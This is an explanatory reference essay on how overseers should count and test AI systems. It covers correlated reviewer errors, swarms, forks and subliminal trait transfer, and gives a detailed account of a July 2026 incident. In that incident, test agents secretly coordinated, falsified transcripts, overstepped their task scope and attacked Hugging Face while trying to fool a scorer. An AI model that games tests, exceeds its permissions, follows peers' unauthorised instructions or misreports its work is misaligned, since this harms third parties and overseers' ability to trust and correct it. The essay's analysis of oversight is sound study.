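Outsiders often can't fill in any of the table. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written code changes on GitHub that an AI tool had also reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them. But they point out that a product is neither a model nor a company, so knowing that the product was the same isn't enough to fill in any row.

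### Different origins, same mistakes

A column full of noes wouldn't make two AIs independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from one developer, or with the same base architecture, are especially likely to make the same mistakes, which seems to favour hiring a reviewer from another company. More recent results make that look less useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and measured how far their errors coincided. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of n judges then carries about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

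n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel consisted of five open models, each with two styles of prompt. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, the formula gives 3.5 independent judges. A panel of three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, was much more accurate but was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as leading models all from Google. Mixing strong and weak models was the most effective way to add independent evidence, although the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate on one of the two test sets.

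The two studies are compatible, since the earlier one also found more shared errors among accurate models. Together they suggest that independence of errors is a separate premise. An overseer has to measure it and can't infer it from who trained each model.

### Exact definitions of swarm, fork and recurring persona

A swarm is a group of many instances that have separate contexts and work towards the same goal, with the output of some reaching the contexts of others through messages or shared memory. The goal may come from a shared reward in training or from common instructions. The instances usually have identical parameters, but they don't have to. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that is narrower in one way, because it requires a main agent in charge. That agent creates subagents as it goes and gives each its own role, model, tools and context, so the members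 can run on different models.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case, in which one set of weights runs a chief executive and up to eight specialists. These agents write on a message board, keep documents in a shared archive, and can read one another's full records. Training applies a single score for the whole organisation to every token any agent produced, without estimating who contributed what. The agents therefore share parameters, memory and reward but work in separate contexts. They have different job titles but arguably only one role in training, since they all have the same incentive.

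*AI Safety* (2026) describes a borderline case in which OpenAI agents in separate evaluation runs came to exchange information through a service they could all reach. They had a channel, but they formed a swarm only if they were also working towards a shared end. A thousand instances that behave alike without a channel are not a swarm on this definition, even if their identical parameters lead them to coordinate.

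A fork occurs when two lines of action share a history up to some point and then continue separately. When a model forks, the two lines share pretraining but have different parameters after separate fine-tuning. When a running process forks, the two lines have identical parameters and the same context up to the fork, after which their contexts diverge. A fork in Claude Code is a borderline case because the new subagent eventually reports back to the parent, so the lines partly rejoin.

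Two actions share a recurring persona when they come from models with different weights but similar traits and apparent values. This rules out the identical-parameters relation, and none of the other six relations has to hold. Someone has to judge how close the resemblance is. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit thinks a developer with enough data could probably recreate a character fairly faithfully by fine-tuning a different model. The closest human parallel Kulveit can find is the tulku, a Tibetan lama recognised in childhood as a reincarnation and raised as if he were his predecessor. A new release under an old product name is a borderline case. Its weights have changed and its character is mostly familiar, but users may disagree about whether it is the same character.

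### An audit in six steps

Kulveit advises researchers to ask whether a safety conclusion would still hold under different assumptions about what the individual is, or even if there were no self. The audit below combines that question with Hebbar's relations. The ideas come from the sources, but the combination is original to this reference and has no track record as a method.

1. Write down the scheme's promise in a form that could turn out to be false. "The system is safe" is too vague. "A person will see any patch that copies passwords before it runs" is specific enough.
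2. Mark every use of "the AI" in the argument for the promise, including variants such as "another model" and "a second opinion".
3. Replace each one with a sameness relation, or with the statement that a certain relation doesn't hold.
4. Find which relation the argument needs, by swapping in other relations and checking whether the next step still follows.
5. Test the argument on a swarm, a fork and a recurring persona.
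6. State the weakest premise that restores the promise. A weaker premise assumes less, so there are fewer ways for it to be false.

The third step often exposes an ambiguity. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in which "a separate agent" approves or denies certain actions of a coding agent that previously needed a user's approval. "Separate" might mean a new context, different weights or a different reward. A new context would support the claim that the reviewer hasn't read the coding agent's whole conversation, but not the claim that one flaw in training can't affect both agents. That second claim would require at least different weights.

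In the fourth step, the relation that is convenient for the overseer may not be the one that drives the AI's behaviour. This matters if a promise depends on an AI having no reason to protect some other instance or model. *The Artificial Self* reports that different models tend to adopt different identities, such as the instance, the model or the persona. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows that training can change this. Some models were trained to regard themselves as their weights alone, and others to include the tools, access and memory they act through. In four of the five models tested, the versions trained to include these objected less often to the deletion of their weights.

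### Two auditors from one firm

The steps also apply to people. Suppose an accountancy firm sends two auditors, Ruth and Omar, to check the accounts of a chain of shops. Each misses one serious error in twenty. The firm promises that at most one in 400 will get past both, because "another auditor" will check whatever one auditor misses.

That phrase is the one to mark. Ruth and Omar are different people, but they learned from the same manual, which is a little like shared pretraining. They work from the same file of documents, and they get the same bonus if the client stays. If "another auditor" just means a different person, the figure of one in 400 doesn't follow. As with the two AI reviewers, it assumes that their misses are unrelated. If each misses a share p of the errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

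p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this comes to 0.012, or about one error in 83. This fairly modest correlation makes the error rate nearly five times what the firm promised.

Each of the three kinds of system can weaken the firm's argument. If Ruth and Omar work as a team and talk all day, Omar may approve whatever Ruth has initialled without checking it, which raises ρ. If Omar leaves to found a rival firm, as in a fork, he keeps the blind spots he got from the manual, so a client who hires him for his independence gets less of it than expected. If Ruth retires and her successor adopts her careful manner, the client may feel that nothing has changed, but the one-in-twenty figure still applies only to Ruth.

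Complete independence would restore the promise, but the firm doesn't need it. Given Ruth's record, Omar only has to catch 19 in 20 of the serious errors that she misses. With the correlation above, he would catch only about three in four. The firm might do better to pair Ruth with a checker who tends to miss different errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for this reason that even an imperfect AI can be a valuable check on people, who get tired and stop noticing things. The firm can test whether any second checker catches enough of the errors Ruth misses by using old accounts that she passed and that later proved wrong, though this sample will leave out errors that were never discovered.

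## Many instances acting together

OpenAI agents in separate test runs found a common channel, and for several days in July 2026 hundreds of them worked together. It was unclear whether they counted as a swarm until investigators read enough of their messages to establish that they shared a goal. It is harder to say whether they were hundreds of AIs or one, and the answer affects what their overseers should have tested beforehand.

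### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program, a known flaw in it, and instructions to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. Of those that later joined the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

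The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program gives an attacker no way to reach the data through the specified flaw. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. The technical barriers that should have kept the agents apart, and off the internet, had failed. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

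The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They had worked out the hidden data for every task within hours, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. They hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so each agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

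### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, its sender gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent decided to delegate, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

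The group was less centralised than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it calls this agent "the new boss" of a "sprawling hierarchy". Other agents issued nine-tenths of the assignments even while the coordinator was active. The coordinator also had only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents led and sorted volunteers into "lanes".

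The agents developed conventions for sharing resources, including the commands HOLD, VETO and STOP. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and the agent responsible for it didn't answer messages. A second agent, which had a copy, looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and restored the file. The first agent eventually came back and thanked it.

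Other attempts to coordinate went badly. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky step and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and wondered whether this was reckless or malicious. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator assigned agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One volunteer received permission on condition that it accept "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget and objected that it would forfeit its own chance. After the others pressed it, it concluded that its chance was probably close to nothing anyway. Most of these volunteers wrongly believed that the scorer would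 disqualify them whatever they did, so some may have thrown away runs that would have passed.

Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, and OpenAI quotes a few others that left the board. The group also respected some limits. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

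### What the investigators had to work with

Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

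Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings. It limited them to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. They state that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls.

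The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, although agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of these transcripts. Nobody could read so much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that it made the group look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. They had no access to the internal model.

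The counts of agents and messages are therefore much more reliable than anything the investigators could establish about motives, but the rival explanations of the incident differ mainly over motives.

### Three explanations of collective behaviour

The simplest explanation is that the agents acted alike because they were similar and in similar trouble. Nearly all of them had the same weights, and most were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

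The way the boards began also supports this explanation. Agents had built an earlier message board during training, but OpenAI erased it in early July when it rebuilt the service they were using. On 8 July, new agents that couldn't read the old messages created two more boards about five hours apart, and the agent that created the second didn't know about the first. The tendency to create boards must therefore have come from the weights and the situation. OpenAI believes it began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and found that unauthorised communication became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the internal model.

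On 11 July one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed the result and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Similar dispositions alone don't explain this rise. Perhaps every agent would have taken such an opportunity as soon as it heard of one, but those that saw the post also saw hundreds of peers joining in.

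That suggests a second explanation, that goals spread through messages. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident. In its clearest example, an agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the sender had no more authority than it did. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

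The investigators also had an AI tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
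| Getting a fresh copy of the program to be attacked | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these tags closely. If the tags are roughly right, almost every agent had its own reason to join, and only a minority mentioned the group. The mistaken belief that the scorer checked each agent's methods may have spread more widely on the board than anything else, and it kept agents working for days on a problem they had already solved. An overseer who looks only for bad goals passing between instances could miss a factual error that does as much damage.

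The third explanation treats the group as an agent with its own aims, meaning that those aims would predict its behaviour well. The coordinator's project continued after its originator handed over the work. Agents referred to themselves as a "collective", and some gave up their own runs for it. The writer Venkatesh Rao points out that if we treat the group as the unit, messages between its members look less like communication and more like internal state, like scratch notes that feed back into a mathematician's thinking.

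In *AI*, an essay on the incident, Baronchelli argues more cautiously that a group can remember, learn and solve problems without a central mind, as long as useful information is kept and shared. That seems right, and the July agents did all of this, but it doesn't establish that the group had aims of its own. The group and most of its members mainly wanted to fool the scorer, so we can't tell from their behaviour whose aim it was.

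The evidence is mixed in the few cases where the two interests diverged. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great. Most of the volunteers who went ahead thought they had little to lose, but some took risks that could gain them nothing, and one described this as altruistic.

### Experiments that could separate them

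A laboratory could test the first two explanations against each other by giving fresh instances the same impossible task in a sealed environment with a dummy company to attack. Some instances would work alone. A second set would also receive the group's technical findings as plain notes. A third would receive the same findings in messages from other agents who ask for help, hand out work and give permission. Let a, n and m be the shares of these three sets that attack the dummy company. Then:

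m − a = (n − a) + (m − n)

The first bracket measures the effect of information and the second the effect of peers. If the agents' dispositions explain the attack, n should be high and m only slightly higher, since agents that know of an opening will use it without encouragement. If goals spread through messages, n should be low and m much higher. The July figures can't replace this experiment, because the agents on the board were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

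To detect a group agent, an experimenter would have to separate the group's aims from those of its members. The experimenter could keep the board running while gradually replacing the members with instances whose tasks are solvable, and which therefore have no reason to care about the scorer. If the newcomers leave their solvable tasks to work on fooling the scorer, something other than their original goals is driving them, though that could still be ordinary persuasion. A stronger test would compare two forecasts of the group's behaviour, one based on each agent's task and the messages it has read, and the other only on the group's supposed aim. If the second forecast is as accurate as the first, for instance in predicting how the work is reorganised after a coordinator disappears, then treating the group as one agent is justified.

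Something like that disappearance happened early on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board fell sharply, and the remaining agents didn't rebuild the operation to anything near its former size. A determined group agent might have tried harder, but the group had lost a large share of its members, and the attack had produced little of use. For now, the first two explanations account for nearly everything the investigators describe.

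### Swarm or tribe

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that these agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. Morris describes members of a swarm as responding only to their neighbours, as ants follow a scent and birds stay close to the birds beside them, whereas tribes depend on shared knowledge. People copy their peers, which produces norms. They emulate those with prestige, which produces ideals they will make personal sacrifices for, and they preserve past practices, which produces institutions that outlast any member. Morris sees the same development in the commands the agents invented, the experiments they volunteered for, and the digital signatures they introduced to prove who wrote a message.

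A tribe is one kind of swarm under the broader definition, which requires only a channel and a shared goal, but the distinction still matters in practice. A swarm in Morris's sense can't be stopped by removing its leader, because it has none, but a few planted members can mislead the rest. A group can catch impostors if it checks identities, and it can train replacements if it keeps records.

The evidence for norms is good, since agents obeyed HOLD requests and appealed to precedent, but the evidence for institutions is thinner. The signatures appeared only on 13 July, on 429 of roughly 63,000 messages, and at least one agent acted on a signature it hadn't checked. Morris also interprets the agents' falsified records as an attempt to leave a flattering history of themselves, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the automated scorer.

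Morris adds that the agents spontaneously went through the same steps as human evolution. A less dramatic explanation is that they already knew how human organisations work. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of vetoes, deadlines and signatures, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

### Teams that developers set up on purpose

Cooperation between instances isn't a fault in itself. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their own agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" to hear what OpenAI's agents had done.

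Companies also have a strong commercial reason to let agents communicate, because it can improve the agents' performance. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) studied teams of agents with a shared directory and no assigned roles, much like the arrangement the July agents made for themselves. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents succeeded as often as 4k agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. In another task, four communicating agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits. The best of four separate runs needed 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution needed 2,461.

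If a group can solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, a safety test of single instances will underestimate what the group can do. But Park and colleagues found that separate agents could do better when computing power was scarce or when there was no clear measure of progress. The July agents had plenty of computing power but almost no feedback from the scorer, which may be why they put so much joint effort into getting past a check that didn't exist.

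Google's swarm command also relies on a shared message board, but a user starts the group, the board is a documented part of the product, and a verifier checks the work. Google's related Teamwork feature adds restrictions, which KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes. Each agent receives only the files and tools it needs for its part of the job. Automatic checkers, such as a simulator or a mathematical proof checker, test whether solutions work. When a team converts a large program, the new version must pass the original, unchanged tests, so agents can't succeed by rewriting them.

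This is a sensible response to agents like the ones in July, which spent most of their effort on the scorer. But this kind of checker evaluates only the product, not how the agents produced it. A team could use a password it had no right to use, deliver a correct program, and still pass every test.

A visible board also doesn't help much if nobody can keep up with it. The July agents wrote tens of thousands of messages in five days, many in dense private shorthand. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. His example is a run in which OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one problem. A ban would cover that run, but it might well have missed the July group, because OpenAI launched many separate agents that then became a swarm. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to cover any large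 set of instances that could find a way to communicate.

Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues see groups of agents as a possible route to safety. They would combine agents in ways that people can follow, while limiting each one's abilities, tools and resources. Such a design would also have to stop agents from getting around these limits by handing projects to one another. In the July handover, the first coordinator's budget was running down, which should have ended its project, but it passed its notes to an agent with a larger budget.

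### Making the shared environment safe

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that aligning models one at a time isn't enough. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with a full catch, and fewer captains heed the next warning. Law and reputation give people some reason to hold back, but AI agents mostly have neither. Bariach and Law call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" when its interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict from how each agent is aligned. They expect such swarms because agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group, and because every environment will also contain unaligned agents.

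The July incident fits the second of these reasons better than the first. It doesn't demonstrate the first because the agents weren't well aligned to begin with. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had already become more common during training. The agents that refused also didn't lose out to the others as the ninety captains did, since the attack earned nobody a better score. The incident fits the second reason because one message was enough to make an agent with real qualms abandon them, and its overseers could have tested it alone many times without finding this out. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) looks ahead to agents that bargain on behalf of different owners, and concludes that whether a single model behaves well is now a question of "the wrong size".

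Bariach and Law don't regard work on the environment as a replacement for training safe models, and OpenAI's response included both. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, which addresses the dispositions in the first explanation. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses the spread of goals. To change the environment, it has further isolated test runs from one another and from the internet. The chain-of-thought monitors it now requires weren't running on these tests in July. OpenAI has since calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

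Better detection would have helped little unless someone recognised the significance of what was detected. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled the outage in early July didn't know how extensive the communication was. They treated the episode as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the tests.

The tests assumed that each run was separate, meaning that runs shared no memory and no text from one run reached the context of another. Overseers can check this directly, without deciding whether 1,200 cooperating instances are one agent. They could place a harmless, distinctive phrase in one run's files and search for it in the contexts of all the others. If it turns up, the runs aren't separate, and results that treat them as independent no longer hold. If it doesn't, the check has covered only the routes that phrase could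 have taken, so overseers would need to repeat it with other kinds of material and whenever the infrastructure changes.

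## Copies that split from one model or process

Two runs that come from one set of weights or one conversation may carry the same flaw, the same unfinished plan, or the same permission from their overseers, even if they share no memory and exchange no text. Because nothing has to pass between the runs after they separate, a search for leaked phrases won't reveal what they have in common, and an overseer has to know how they split.

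### Four kinds of split

The most complete kind of split duplicates a running process. Suppose an instance is halfway through planning a warehouse move, and the software copies it so that one branch can book the lorries while the other draws up the staff rota. If the software also copies the stored keys and values, both branches can inherit a plan that the original had formed but not yet written down, like the "rabbit" in the couplet.

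An operator can also restart a process from a saved state. A run started on Thursday from Monday's snapshot has only Monday's context, so it lacks any correction made on Tuesday and any record of a permission withdrawn that day. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that an AI keeps its identity when someone switches it off and on again, which they compare to cutting and pasting a file. If the original is still running, or if someone starts a second run from the same snapshot, the restart is like copying and pasting instead.

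A developer can fine-tune one model into two versions, such as one for legal research and one for customer service. Neither version inherits a conversation. Training for one task can affect a model's behavior well beyond that task. Beckmann and Butlin point to experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in unrelated contexts.

Finally, a developer can train a successor (the student) on the outputs of a predecessor (the teacher), which is called distillation. The student may start from the same base model as the teacher or from a quite different one.

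| Split | Weights | Context | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated process | Identical | Everything up to the split | Copied, or rebuilt from the text |
| Restart from a saved state | Identical, if the operator loads the same model | Everything up to the save | Loaded, or rebuilt from the text |
| Fine-tuning in two directions | Different, from a common start | None | None |
| Successor trained on outputs | Different, with a common start only if the base is the same | None | None |

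### Parfit's argument from division

Philosophers have long discussed the first kind of split as a thought experiment about people. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, takes up a case from David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and house each half in a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person would survive if surgeons moved the whole brain into another body and the character and memories came with it.
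2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain, so a person would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. If surgeons move both halves, each resulting person is related to the original exactly as the lone survivor in step 2 was.
4. The original can't have failed to survive, because the operation has worked twice. "How could a double success be a failure?"
5. The original can't be only one of the two, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing favours either.
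6. The original can't be both, because they are different people who could live at opposite ends of the earth.
7. So the original survives as two people without being either of them, and what matters in survival is not identity.

Parfit acknowledges that anyone who rejects the first step would need a different case. The step is easier to accept for software, since few people would say that moving a conversation to another server destroys anything important.

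Parfit uses two cases other than division to argue that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Division alone doesn't show this, since each branch begins as a full match for the original. In the first of his cases, two people fuse. One hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. This is neither clearly survival nor clearly death for the original two.

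In Parfit's second example, imaginary beings reproduce by dividing repeatedly. Each is as close to its immediate offshoots as you are to yourself tomorrow, but it may share no memories, intentions or traits with a remote descendant. Parfit calls the direct links between beings connectedness, and overlapping chains of those links continuity. After many divisions, connectedness can disappear even though continuity remains. Parfit suggests that connectedness is more important.

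David Lewis agreed with Parfit about what matters but wanted to keep identity as well. On his account, two people shared a body and a stream of thought until the split. Parfit objected that if one of them dies soon afterwards, that person hasn't survived, however long the other lives. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis replied that before the split the two share every thought, so neither can wish for their own survival in particular, only that at least one survives or that both do.

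Lewis thinks the first wish is enough, and illustrates it with an insurance scheme from a novel. The insurer records your mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats the recording as the moment of division. An AI restarted from a saved state fits the same description if the original kept running after the save.

Lewis's account is consistent, but it makes the number of individuals depend on the future. If a developer splits an approved model into ten next year, then on this account there were already ten individuals when it was approved. An overseer who has to record a number today can't use this account. Parfit's approach is more practical because it lets the overseer leave the count open and ask which relation to the original a particular decision relied on.

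### Approvals, promises and blame

An approval usually combines a permission with a finding that something had a certain property when people tested it. When the AI splits, a branch keeps the finding to the extent that it keeps whatever produced the test result, so the finding still applies in full to an exact copy of the weights in the same setting. The permission doesn't multiply with the copies. If a warehouse owner lets an instance spend $500 on lorries and the software then duplicates the instance, both copies have the owner's consent in their contexts, but the owner agreed to only $500 in total. The software has to keep the balance outside the branches, in one account that both draw on.

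Even if philosophers agreed about identity, it would be a poor guide to whether findings about an AI still apply. Under Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition, an AI that takes a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to misbehave, is still the same AI. An approval tied to identity would therefore remain valid after the change that the tests were supposed to rule out.

Parfit proposes versions of promises and responsibility that don't presuppose one continuing person, and calls them q-promises and q-responsibility. Lewis's two wishes help to sort the promises. If an instance promises not to email a supplier before Friday, every branch must keep that promise, because one email breaks it. If the instance promises to pay a refund, only one branch should pay it, or the customer gets the money twice. Whoever splits the process needs to decide which branch takes over each promise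 that only one branch should keep.

Both branches share equally in anything the original did before the split. For later acts, an investigator has to find where the cause arose. If one branch leaks a file because of a web page that only it has read, the other branch may be sound. If the tendency to leak came from the weights they share, stopping the branch that leaked leaves the cause in place. The penalties that Arbel and colleagues propose may then rightly apply to branches that haven't yet done anything wrong.

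### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass to a successor trained on text even after the developer removes anything objectionable from that text. Filtering is therefore not enough to control this kind of branch, although it looks like the easiest kind to control. They named the effect subliminal learning, and Tang and colleagues later studied it with animals and lists of numbers.

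van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal and had this teacher continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them without the prompt about the animal. A control student trained on lists from a teacher that had no such prompt. Both students then answered neutral questions about their favourite animal.

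With Alibaba's Qwen model, the students favoured several of the animals, though they named elephants, dogs and tigers less often than the controls did. Preferences for politicians were passed on more strongly. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. The Ministral model showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would not have helped much in detecting these preferences, because a simple classifier barely beat chance at telling a teacher's lists from control lists.

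A student model picks up a teacher's preference much more strongly when the two share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. Llama had named no cats in 1,000 answers before training, so even this small figure is a real effect.

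Tang and colleagues found some transfer between small models with no shared starting point, but they also found a similar gap in the size of the transfer. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student had started as the same model, and 0.8 points when they shared neither starting weights nor data order. The gap can close when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token and not just from its text. In that setting, a teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher from the student's own base in 13 of 30 pairs.

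*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same base model can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it talk about cats. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that one direction, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't have the same effect.

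Behaviours and skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, training a student on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone, and all the tasks were artificial. The results therefore show that this transfer can happen, but not how often it does.

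Evidence also suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% without it.

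That dependence is a problem for testers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a liking for owls down ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the base model on numbers produced by the previous generation. The first generation of students named owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Much as in Parfit's family of dividing beings, the chain was unbroken but direct resemblance weakened. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding that shift to an untouched copy of the base model made it name owls in about 19% of answers, also without the system prompt. The researchers picked two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rate of decay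 may not be typical.

An overseer therefore has good reason to record which models supplied training data for which others, and to keep that record even if a filter has removed everything suspicious from the data. But a shared lineage doesn't make teacher and student one agent. A student that picks up its teacher's preference for owls has none of the teacher's memories, and nothing in these experiments gives it a reason to help the teacher. A developer also can't rely on good traits being passed down. The student fell short of its teacher in every one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, so a developer should check a successor for its teacher's known faults but not assume that it is as safe as its teacher.

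### How far a test result carries

Suppose tests leave a developer 95% confident that a model never sends customers' data outside the company. The developer fine-tunes the model into ten branches, each of which has a 5% chance of losing this property, independently of the others. Assume that fine-tuning can't supply the property if the parent lacked it. Treating the confidence as a probability gives:

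One particular branch keeps it: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

All ten keep it: 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Each branch looks nearly as safe as the parent, but there is a 43% chance that at least one of them isn't safe.

Independence is doubtful because the branches may share training data and methods. If, at the opposite extreme, the branches all keep the property or all lose it together, the chance that all ten are safe rises to 90%. In an intermediate case, a shared data set might have a 4% chance of destroying the property in every branch, while each branch has about a 1% chance of losing it separately. The total risk to each branch is still 5%.

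| How losses occur | One particular branch is safe | All ten are safe | At least one is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 57% | 95% |
| Mostly from a shared cause | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| All together | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Correlation concentrates the losses in fewer cases, so all ten branches are more likely to be sound, which helps a developer who wants to release them all. It also makes it more likely that every branch fails, which hurts a developer who keeps them as backups and needs only one to be sound. These two needs match Lewis's two wishes, and a safety approval for a whole family of models requires the stronger one, that every branch is sound.

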